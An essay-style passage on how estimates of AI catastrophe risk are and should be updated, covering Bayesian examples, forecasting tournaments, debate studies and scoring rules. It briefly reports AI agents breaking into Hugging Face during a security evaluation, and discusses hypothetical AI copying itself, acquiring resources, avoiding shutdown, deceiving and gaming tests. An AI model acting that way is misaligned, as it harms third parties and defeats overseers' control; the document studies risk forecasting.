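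Expecting to be more worried later is a reason to be more worried now only if the future self is a better judge. People with a phobia of flying know that they will think a crash is likely once they board, but they shouldn't raise their estimate now. Carlsmith trusts his future self about AI because he will have seen far more of it by then. By the same reasoning, he accepts that if his future self turns out to be calm, his present self is missing something. A sceptic who thinks that clever machines alarm people for bad reasons can predict their own alarm without becoming more worried today.

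### The river with a waterfall

People who think catastrophe is unlikely should usually expect to become less worried, since they expect the evidence to point towards safety. Katja Grace gave Carlsmith an example of a case in which they shouldn't expect to become less worried.

You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after one mile will tell you so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. There is an 80% chance that you will pass the one-mile point without seeing a sign, and your credence that you will die will then rise to 10%. You can therefore predict that you will probably become more worried about dying, even though you think death is unlikely.

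A person who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, and catastrophe a 10% chance if it does, is in the same position. Their credence in catastrophe is 8%, and it will probably rise towards 10% as AGI comes closer. If AGI then proves safe, their credence will fall. But AGI's arrival alone can't raise it above 10%. If their credence is 50% when AGI arrives, they need to point to other evidence that they hadn't expected, or admit that they never really believed the 10%.

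The example assumes you can't hear how big the waterfall is before you reach it. If early AI systems give good evidence about how dangerous later ones will be, some of the reassurance could come before AGI.

### Why clarity may lower worry

*We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* (Garfinkel 2022) describes the opposite pattern. Someone who has heard only the rough arguments about one of the most plausible threats to humanity's survival might reasonably give a 10% credence to that threat being serious. If they could then understand it much better, they would have about a 90% chance of becoming less worried.

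Climate change is a much easier threat to understand than AI catastrophe. Climate scientists have tested models, records of past temperature changes, and precise concepts such as sea level. People who study AI catastrophe have abstract arguments, ambiguous words such as "intelligence", and experiments on systems that may be very different from future ones. Garfinkel finds it hard to see how anyone could become really confident that AI poses little danger, even if that is true. Study can therefore reduce worry about climate change while leaving worry about AI unchanged.

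He compares this to two slot machines, each with a 90% chance of never paying out. You can look up the model number of one machine, but the other has no markings. You will probably soon learn that the marked machine never pays out, while still giving the unmarked one a 10% chance of being a machine that does. You should then prefer the unmarked machine, although you had no reason to think it better at the start.

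Garfinkel suggests that only about six threats might have looked this serious at first: nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, nanotechnology, overpopulation and misaligned AI. If each independently started at 10%, and researchers could settle all of them except AI, there would be a 59% chance of AI being the only worry left. AI's place at the top of many people's lists is therefore weak evidence that it is more dangerous than the others. But this is no reason to lower the 10%, which already allows for the likely good news. He thinks people can sensibly put AI first while expecting to find in hindsight that they worried too much.

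One commenter thought 10% was too high a starting credence, arguing that a person who expects to end up at 1% for 99 of 100 such threats, and at certainty for the other one, should start at about 2%. Garfinkel answered that he meant only the most plausible threats, and that for something like the collapse of honeybee populations he would start below 1%. He also excludes people who find the existing arguments for AI catastrophe nearly decisive, since someone with a credence of 90% should expect greater clarity to make them more worried.

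Either Grace's pattern or Garfinkel's can be right for the same person, depending on what that person learns first. The table uses the earlier 8% credence, which is the product of an 80% chance that AGI arrives and a 10% chance that it is catastrophic if it does.

| What the person learns first | Likely result | Unlikely result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AGI will arrive | 80% chance of rising to 10% | 20% chance of falling to 0% |
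| Whether AGI would be catastrophic | 90% chance of falling to 0% | 10% chance of rising to 80% |

Both rows average 8%. Someone who expects AGI to arrive before anyone understands its dangers should expect to become slightly more worried. If they expect safety research to settle the question first, they should expect to become much less worried, with a small chance of becoming very worried.

### Evidence from things that didn't happen

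Developers have released many AI models without causing an existential catastrophe. How much that should reassure people depends on the probability of catastrophe they had assigned to each release. Alexander works through a similar case in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. Some commentators argued that people who had warned of escalation were wrong, because Vladimir Putin hadn't used nuclear weapons after the United States sent Ukraine three new kinds of weapon. Suppose one theory gives each new weapon a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear attack and another gives it no chance. If you start with even odds between them, three safe deliveries multiply the odds of the first theory by 0.98³, or about 0.94, which lowers its probability only from 50% to 48.5%.

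A theory that gave each step a higher risk would lose far more. The table applies the same calculation to three AI releases.

| Claimed risk of disaster per release | Probability of the theory after three safe releases, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| 2% | 48.5% |
| 20% | 34% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 0.1% |

If the theory gives each release a 2% chance of catastrophe, it would take 109 safe releases to lower the theory's probability to 10%. So forecasters should lose trust for false alarms in proportion to how confident they were. Someone who said "this will kill us" three times has little credibility left, but a forecaster loses almost none by saying "this probably won't, but it might".

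Many warnings about AI concern a risk that changes as AI becomes more powerful. Alexander compares AI to an experimental drug. A doctor warns a patient that 100 mg may not be safe, and it is. The doctor repeats the warning at 250 mg and 500 mg, and the patient, who has stopped listening, dies at 1,000 mg. Opponents of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, similarly argued that people had worried about smaller AI models that turned out to be harmless. Alexander replies that AI will almost certainly become powerful enough to be dangerous at some point, so each warning concerns whether that point has come.

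Safe generations of AI models can lower the overall risk of a disaster while raising the risk from the next generation. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will never cause a disaster, and a 5% chance for each of the next ten generations that it will be the one that does. After three safe generations, the probability of a disaster from any later generation is 41%, down from 50% at the start, but the probability of a disaster from the next one has risen from 5% to 5.9%.

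*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. If the same is true of AI risk, people will change their probabilities too much after each uneventful model release and too little after a very surprising incident.

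### The Hugging Face incident as evidence

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation (OpenAI 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*). Whether this should raise someone's P(doom) depends on what they had expected.

People who expect catastrophe had made different predictions. Some thought that dangerous AI would misbehave visibly for years beforehand. Others thought everything would look fine until things suddenly went wrong, so a noisy break-in would surprise them. Sceptics disagreed too. In 2023 Carlsmith listed signs that a sceptic might expect to see, including an absence of deception and of systems gaming their tests. But some optimists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected accidents to force precautions in time.

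The table gives one person's made-up credences in these four views, and how likely each view made an incident of this kind.

| View | Before | Chance of such an incident | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe comes, with visible misbehaviour first | 10% | 60% | 17.6% |
| Catastrophe comes without warning | 10% | 20% | 5.9% |
| No catastrophe, because systems keep to their instructions | 40% | 5% | 5.9% |
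| No catastrophe, because people fix misbehaving systems in time | 40% | 60% | 70.6% |

The incident raises the probability that AI systems act outside their instructions from 60% to 94%. It also lowers the probability that any catastrophe would arrive without warning from 50% to 25%. The two effects nearly cancel, so P(doom) rises only from 20% to 23.5%. The reasons for optimism change most, from trusting the systems to trusting people to fix them.

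These numbers are easy to dispute. A sceptic could say that the agents were taking a hacking test and hacked too much, as an over-literal but obedient system might. If that objection raises the 5% in the third row to 40%, P(doom) falls to 17%. The incident also doesn't help us choose between the first and last rows, because it was equally likely under both. Telling those views apart would require watching what developers and governments do next, and whether the same thing keeps happening.

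People may also be tempted to choose likelihoods after the event that suit their conclusion. One way to check for this is to work out how a month without an incident would have changed the estimate. With the numbers in the table, it would have lowered P(doom) from 20% to 18%. Carlsmith recalls hearing someone worried about AI say they would accept empirical arguments for concern, but only theoretical arguments for comfort. A person who reasons like that will become more worried whatever happens, as Spee's judges did.

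### Beliefs that move too much

Somebody whose P(doom) jumps with every headline may be changing their mind more than the news justifies. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, offer a way to test this without knowing what the right credence is. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at certainty, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. If a person updates by Bayes' rule, the two should match on average over any period:

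expected sum of (change in p)² = expected fall in p(1 − p)

A person about to watch two tosses of a fair coin wants to know whether both will land heads. Their credence starts at 25%, so their uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is heads, their credence goes to 50% and then to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16 either way. If the first toss is tails, it goes straight to 0%, a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which matches the initial uncertainty, as it should.

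A person who starts at a P(doom) of 10% has an uncertainty of 0.09, so they should expect 0.09 of movement before they learn the outcome. It could come as nine changes of ten points or 900 changes of one point. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa calculates that someone at 50% should expect 2,500 one-point changes, or four to five a week if the evidence arrives evenly over ten years. A reply to the post points out that the evidence may arrive much less evenly. If catastrophe is equally likely at any time in those ten years and gives no warning, the person's credence will fall by about a tenth of a point in a typical week, and will change by more than a point in a single week only if the catastrophe happens.

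One person's record can fail the test only if it moves a great deal. If expected movement is 0.09, the chance of movement above 1.8 is at most 5%. Someone who starts at 10% and switches between 10% and 20% every week would take about three and a half years to reach 1.8. Augenblick and Rabin derive somewhat stricter cut-offs, but a single record still can't fail for moving too little.

Carlsmith's reported swings between about 1% and 10% look harder to defend. If he started at 5%, six swings of that size would account for all the movement he should expect before learning the outcome. Grace suggested to him that a person can keep only part of the evidence in mind at a time, and that different parts come to mind on different days. If so, the swings aren't updates on new evidence, and an average of the daily figures would be a better guide to his credence than any one of them.

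Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' credences moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified, and forecasters whose credences moved a lot on one event tended to show the same pattern on others. In large sports betting markets, movement and the fall in uncertainty were close to equal.

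Nobody seems to have published a test of whether forecasts of AI catastrophe are updated rationally. The closest is an analysis of community forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting website, on 199 questions about AI in general. It found no significant departure from rational updating.

The test could be useful for AI catastrophe because it doesn't require waiting for the outcome. It needs the same people to answer the same question repeatedly. AI Impacts' surveys can't supply this, because each round draws a fresh sample, but a standing panel like the Forecasting Research Institute's could. But hundreds of forecasters reacting to the same few events would provide much less information than hundreds of unrelated forecasting records. A forecaster who stayed at 10% whatever happened would also pass, because their movement and their fall in uncertainty would both be zero.

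## What people do when given the arguments

Several studies have recorded how likely people thought an AI catastrophe was before and after they heard or discussed the arguments for it. Newcomers changed their estimates noticeably within about an hour, while people who had already studied the question and disagreed with each other barely changed theirs over weeks or months.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

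The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some on AI and others on subjects such as nuclear war and biological threats. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed teams.

The Forecasting Research Institute could not score forecasts about extinction in time to reward accuracy, so it paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Still, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and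 a 12% chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median superforecaster gave 0.38% and 2.13%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this outcome would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideal Bayesians with the same prior can't keep disagreeing once their credences are common knowledge. Karger and colleagues find the result less puzzling if people were looking for evidence that confirmed their views and faced little risk of soon being embarrassed by a wrong forecast. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

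The contrast between near and distant forecasts only weakly supports this explanation, because someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only when it surpasses people would also forecast an ordinary 2024 and a terrible 2100. Overestimating other people's worry is clearer evidence of bias, though it is a mistake about people rather than about AI. Aumann's theorem also doesn't apply to people with different priors, and these two groups seem to have had very different ones.

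The format may have discouraged people from changing their minds. One participant recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, hastily written notes, and waits of more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten the details. Another doubted that comment threads were adequate for the discussion, and a third wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn.

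Of the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI catastrophe is common, but only 9% of the superforecasters had. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on questions that resolved by mid-2025, so it would be wrong to treat either simply as the worse forecasters.

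Asking for odds instead of percentages can change people's answers more than months of argument do. When the institute asked members of the public for extinction risks as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, their answers were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. One of its employees thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But even a much smaller effect could exceed the eightfold difference between the two groups' medians.

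### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and closer contact. It called the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, describes the project.

The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

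The sceptics read background material on AI risk and could question experts from organisations including Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for a question whose answer might change one of their minds. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

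Everybody estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A large, prosperous population under the permanent control of AI systems wouldn't count.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
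|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Lohn's example of two groups with the same Belief uses the medians from before the discussions, 0.1% and 25%. Other accounts use the medians from after the discussions.

The concerned group's median odds were about 333 times the sceptics' before eight weeks of discussion and 208 times afterwards. The gap in log odds shrank by about 8%.

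Even that much convergence may not have come from the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and a fifth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover. The sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. The project had no comparison group that only followed the news that spring, so we can't tell whether the discussions brought the two sides closer.

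### Questions that would change their minds

The organisers and participants proposed about 250 "cruxes", mostly questions whose answer, known by 2030, would change somebody's estimate for 2100. For the most promising ones, participants estimated the probability of the event in question and the probability of catastrophe if it happened.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If so, the sceptics would become more worried, because they wanted to see theoretical dangers demonstrated. If not, the concerned group would become less worried, because years of progress would have passed without these capabilities appearing. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow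 the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of around 5%.

A question can be informative to both groups without bringing their forecasts together. At least half of the participants in each group had a crux that was at least 5–10% as informative to them as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. For a concerned participant at 25%, such a question might have a 20% chance of lowering their credence to 6.2% and an 80% chance of raising it to 29.7%. For a sceptic at 1%, it might have a 20% chance of raising their credence to 3.4% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 0.4%.

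Two people can expect the answer to a question to bring their probabilities closer together only if they disagree about what the answer will be. Suppose one person puts the probability of AI existential catastrophe at 20% and another puts it at 1%. The first thinks there is a 50% chance that a dangerous capability will appear by 2030, and would move to 30% if it did and 10% if it didn't. The second thinks there is a 10% chance, and would move to 5.5% if it did and 0.5% if it didn't. The gap between them, now 19 points, would grow to 24.5 if the capability appeared and shrink to 9.5 if it didn't. If we put the chance of its appearing at 30%, halfway between their forecasts, the expected gap is 14 points, so learning the answer narrows the gap by 5 points on average.

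Now suppose both gave the capability a 30% chance and would react as before. Their credences today would have to be 16% and 2%, a gap of 14 points, and the average gap afterwards would still be 14 points. Neither person can expect their own credence to rise or fall on average, so if they agree on how likely the capability is, they can't expect the gap to shrink either.

In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term questions. If the two sides mostly expect the same things to happen by 2030, we shouldn't expect the answer to any question about 2030 to bring their views much closer together. The small effect of the METR question therefore doesn't show that either side is ignoring evidence.

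The two sides also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about progress in alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems harmfully seeking power. AI's effects on the economy over the next few years are often discussed but were a weak crux. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. The organisers think participants saw such a change mainly as a sign that their peers had learned something new, but participants may also have wanted to fit in.

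### Where the two sides disagreed

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters hadn't absorbed the arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against this, because the participants had put in many hours and could summarise the other side's case well. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the project noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first point in the concerned group's account of its own view. That point was that many things must go right for humanity to survive, and some of them seem unlikely. It resembles the argument of *AI Survival Stories*, and a person who misses it may think the case for catastrophe depends on one long, fragile chain of events.

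The two groups' forecasts of AI capabilities were closer than their risk estimates. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the sceptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2450, while the concerned group expected this in 2045. Some sceptics thought that physical abilities would matter too, and that many uncommon tasks would still need people.

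The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The median forecast was 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the concerned group. The longer period and the milder outcomes could both have narrowed the gap, so the result doesn't show that the groups disagree only about timing. They still disagreed widely about whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, which the sceptics put at 1% and the concerned group at 32%.

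The groups also had different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were useful for forecasting.

Some of the sceptics still took the danger seriously. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

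### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. His talk lasted about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, including that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

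About 180 people attended the event, and 89 of them answered an anonymous survey both before and after it. Kestin and Soares's *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that respondents' mean probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

The change in the median overstates the effect. Fifty-four people chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one. Because people chose ranges rather than exact probabilities, a move from 59% to 61% would count as 20 points, while a move from 41% to 59% would not count.

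The shift was largest among people who said they had known little about the arguments:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One further person had heard nothing about the topic before.

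Without a control group, it is hard to tell how much of the shift came from the arguments. People who have just heard a speaker predict extinction may feel that a higher number is expected, even in an anonymous poll. The attendees had also chosen a talk with an alarming title, so a less interested audience might react differently. Both authors took part in the event they were evaluating, and Soares has publicly taken a side on the question. Their involvement makes a replication by people without a stake more valuable, though it is not evidence of misconduct.

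In both surveys, people were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Because the wording was the same each time, it can't explain the rise on its own. But some people may have ignored the condition the first time and taken it more seriously after an hour's discussion. The answers also leave out the chance of intervention. If the event had convinced a listener that governments would act, their overall P(doom) could have fallen while their answer to this question rose.

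The survey asked about earlier familiarity only after the event, which is a further weakness of the table. A listener who had just heard several surprising arguments may have decided that they had known little beforehand. If persuaded listeners were more likely to do this, the table would exaggerate the difference between the rows.

The paper gives a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favour of a real upward shift. This compares an equal chance of moving up or down with the chance that best fits the data, which favours the second hypothesis because it was chosen to fit. Averaging over every possible chance of moving up gives about 590 to 1. That is still strong evidence that people's answers rose, but it isn't evidence about whether the arguments were sound. The 4 to 1 ratio for a downward shift among experts comes from two people, and any two people who moved in the same direction would have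 produced it.

### Confidence as a sign of updating

Mean confidence also rose at the Harvard event, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people who raised their probability tended to become more confident (correlation 0.29). Kestin and Soares take this as further evidence that people had updated their beliefs, because the new estimates came with a greater sense of clarity.

But people can also feel that things have become clear because they heard a misleading talk, because an audience seemed to agree, or because they answered the same question a second time. If confidence is about as likely to rise for these reasons as through sound reasoning, we can't tell from the rise which one happened.

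A good argument can make a sensible person less confident in their estimate. Someone who was sure of 5% because they thought AI systems were ordinary tools might hear a serious objection and move to 30%, but feel much less sure of the new number. Their credence would be less resilient, although their reasoning may have improved. The highest level on the survey's confidence scale was a "firm, unchangeable view", and it would be strange for someone to form one after a single evening's discussion.

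### Familiarity with the arguments among AI experts

The Harvard experts rated their own knowledge, but Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with AI experience how well they knew particular ideas. Most of those he invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% of the people he emailed replied.

One idea central to many arguments for AI catastrophe was "instrumental convergence", the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same things along the way, such as resources and self-preservation. 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. (The 21% figure appears incorrectly in the paper's abstract as the share who had heard of it.) But 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced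 AI systems, which means many people accepted the claim without knowing what the term meant.

People who knew the safety literature tended to be more worried. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with its premises.

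His evidence fits other explanations equally well. People who are already worried have a reason to read about AI safety. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample and mostly came through a fellowship programme in which Field took part. They rated the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks at 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics, so this small group could have produced much of the correlation. At Harvard, people's familiarity with the arguments was not significantly related to their estimates before the event.

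Field also ran an experiment with a control group, which the Harvard study lacked. He randomly assigned each person one of four short readings. Three were warnings: an excerpt on alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay on dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a dramatic account of AI's near future. The fourth was a news article about preventing misuse of AI that didn't mention extinction. People rated nine statements about AI before and after reading.

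Concern rose slightly, but not by enough for Field to conclude that the readings had any effect. People responded similarly to Aschenbrenner's scenario and to the news article. Only 87 people continued past the readings, or about 22 per reading if they were evenly divided, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also measured agreement with general statements rather than P(doom). The readings took less than five minutes, so the experiment shows that a short text is unlikely to transform experts' views, but not how they would respond to a longer discussion.

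### Why newcomers moved and opponents barely did

Percentage points exaggerate the contrast between the Harvard newcomers and the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration. The newcomers, who had little familiarity with the topic, rose by an average of 12 points, 600 times the 0.02-point rise in the sceptics' median. But going from 50% to 62% takes a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, while going from 0.10% to 0.12% takes 1.2. A sceptic at 0.10% who reacted as strongly as the newcomers would have moved only to about 0.16%. The newcomers still moved more, and did so in an hour rather than eight weeks, but much of the contrast comes from where each group started.

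People who agree on how strong an argument is can still disagree about the probability of catastrophe because they have different priors, but their log odds should change by similar amounts. Researchers could check this by asking each person how much more likely they would be to encounter an argument that good if catastrophe were coming than if it were not, and comparing the answer with the change in that person's log odds.

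People who trust long arguments to different degrees would also keep disagreeing, even if they understood every step. Under Ord and colleagues' formula, if a sceptic gives a theoretical argument for a 50% risk only a 1% chance of being sound, it can contribute no more than half a percentage point to their credence. For a concerned participant who gives it a 40% chance, it would add 20 points.

One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post asked whether the concerned group trusts long arguments in general or only about AI, since the latter might be special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, and so needs a longer argument than someone who points out that it has never happened before. That explains why the concerned group uses long arguments, but doesn't make them more reliable. The institute proposes studying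 whether the two sides differ in the same way in other debates, and whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast more or less accurately. If they were less accurate on questions with known answers, that would favour the sceptics' caution.

People also keep their estimates when they have already taken an argument into account. All eleven sceptics had been through the 2022 tournament, so much of the case must have been familiar by the spring of 2023. This would also explain why the best-informed people at Harvard changed their estimates least. But if the newcomers were only catching up, they should have ended up near the experts. Instead, all the familiarity groups started at about the same level, and the less familiar people ended with higher estimates. Perhaps the experts knew objections that the newcomers hadn't heard, or perhaps the newcomers overreacted. With only ten experts,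 we can't yet tell which. A study could test this by first asking people which arguments and objections they know, then giving each person one that is new to them. If experts change their estimates after hearing something new, familiarity is probably why they changed them so little at Harvard.

It is harder to tell stubbornness from a well-considered refusal to move. One commenter argued that people who work on AI safety have more to lose by changing their minds, because if they are right, their work may be among the most important in history. Superforecasters would lose little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. But they have a reputation for sober judgement and may not want to risk it on a prediction that sounds like science fiction.

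The adversarial collaboration has provided a way to test this. Its participants wrote down in advance what their credence would be if particular events happened by 2030. If METR finds the dangerous capabilities and a sceptic who said they would go from 1% to 3% stays at 1%, they will need to explain why. The same goes for a concerned participant who said they would become less worried if no such capabilities appeared, but stays just as worried when none do. Some may have good reasons, such as other news in the meantime, but if most people on one side depart from what they wrote in the direction that favours their side, stubbornness will be the most likely explanation.

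### Why movement isn't enough

A rational listener should change their probability after a talk only to the extent that the talk was more or less convincing than they expected. The Harvard audience knew that a well-known advocate would make a case he had spent years preparing. If listeners had allowed for this beforehand, their average change over many such talks should be about zero.

We can't tell from one event whether people made this allowance. All 89 heard the same talk, and if it was better than they expected, it was reasonable for most of those who changed their estimates to raise them. Researchers would learn more by repeating the survey with many speakers on both sides. If audiences know in advance which side they will hear and still regularly move toward the speaker's view, they are failing to allow for an effect they could have predicted.

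Even an average change of zero wouldn't show that people respond to the quality of arguments. To test that, researchers could choose questions whose answers they know but the participants don't, and give people equally polished arguments for true and false conclusions. Comparing how often each kind convinced people would give a likelihood ratio for finding an argument convincing, though the ratio might differ for arguments about AI.

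## Calibration and the weight due to forecasters

Forecasters earn their reputations on questions that later get a definite answer, such as who wins an election or how well an AI model does on a test. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophe. Anyone who gives weight to a good forecaster's P(doom) therefore assumes that skill on other questions carries over to this one.

### Calibration, sharpness and two scoring rules

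Forecasters are calibrated if about one in ten of the claims they give 10% come true, about half of those they give 50%, and so on. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, somebody who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Useful forecasts are also sharp, meaning close to 0% or 100%.

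A scoring rule grades both qualities at once. The two best-known rules for yes-or-no questions are:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Lower scores are better. The table gives the average scores of three forecasters over the 1,000 days.

| Forecaster | Brier | Logarithmic |
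|---|---|---|
| A says 30% every day | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| B says 90% on 250 days, with rain on 225 of them, and 10% on the other 750, with rain on 75 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| C says 100% on B's 250 days and 0% on the rest | 0.10 | infinite |

A and B are both calibrated, but B is sharper and scores much better. C is sharper still but overconfident. C's Brier score is only slightly worse than B's, but its logarithmic score is infinite because C gave a probability of zero to events that happened.

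Both rules are proper, which means forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), researchers told AI models to minimise their Brier scores by aiming for calibration and "resolution", which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster can be sharp, which means giving probabilities close to 0 or 1, but have no resolution because those confident forecasts are wrong.

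### What the scores can't do for small probabilities

Suppose three forecasters give an AI catastrophe by a certain date 10%, 1% and one in a million.

| Forecast | Brier, if it doesn't happen | Brier, if it does | Logarithmic, if it doesn't happen | Logarithmic, if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| One in a million | almost 0 | almost 1 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |

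If the date passes safely, the Brier scores for 10% and 1% differ by 0.0099. That is about the difference between saying 50% and saying 51% about an ordinary event that doesn't happen, so a little luck on any other question would hide it. If the catastrophe does happen, the Brier score barely separates 1% from one in a million, while the logarithmic score does so clearly.

Testing a forecaster's small probabilities takes many similar questions. If an event has a 1% chance each time, the probability that it never happens in 300 independent trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. By the usual 5% standard, a statistician therefore needs about 300 non-events in a row to reject a rate of 1%, and about 3,000 to reject 0.1%. Telling 1% from 10% takes fewer, because each non-event favours the lower rate by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, and 32 in a row favour it by about 20 to 1. A forecaster could find 32 questions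 about coups or epidemics, but superhuman AI will arrive only once.

Scoring also stops rewarding honesty, because nobody would be left to score a forecast after extinction. A forecaster who believes the probability of extinction is p but states q receives a penalty only if humanity survives, so their expected Brier penalty is (1 − p) × q², which is smallest when q is zero. Even someone who thought extinction was 90% likely would do best by stating 0%.

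Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe existential risk as a subject with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". They argue that better methods would be worth having even if they improved forecasts only modestly, and only one to five years ahead, because so many lives are at stake.

### Near-term and conditional questions

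The simplest substitute is to score people on near-term questions and trust the best of them about the distant future. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that skill in forecasting tournaments depends on the kind of question. Experts write tournament questions to be unambiguous and measurable, which real problems seldom are. Only about 1.5% of 14,300 participants in one long-running programme became superforecasters, but the programme selected them for answering clear-cut questions.

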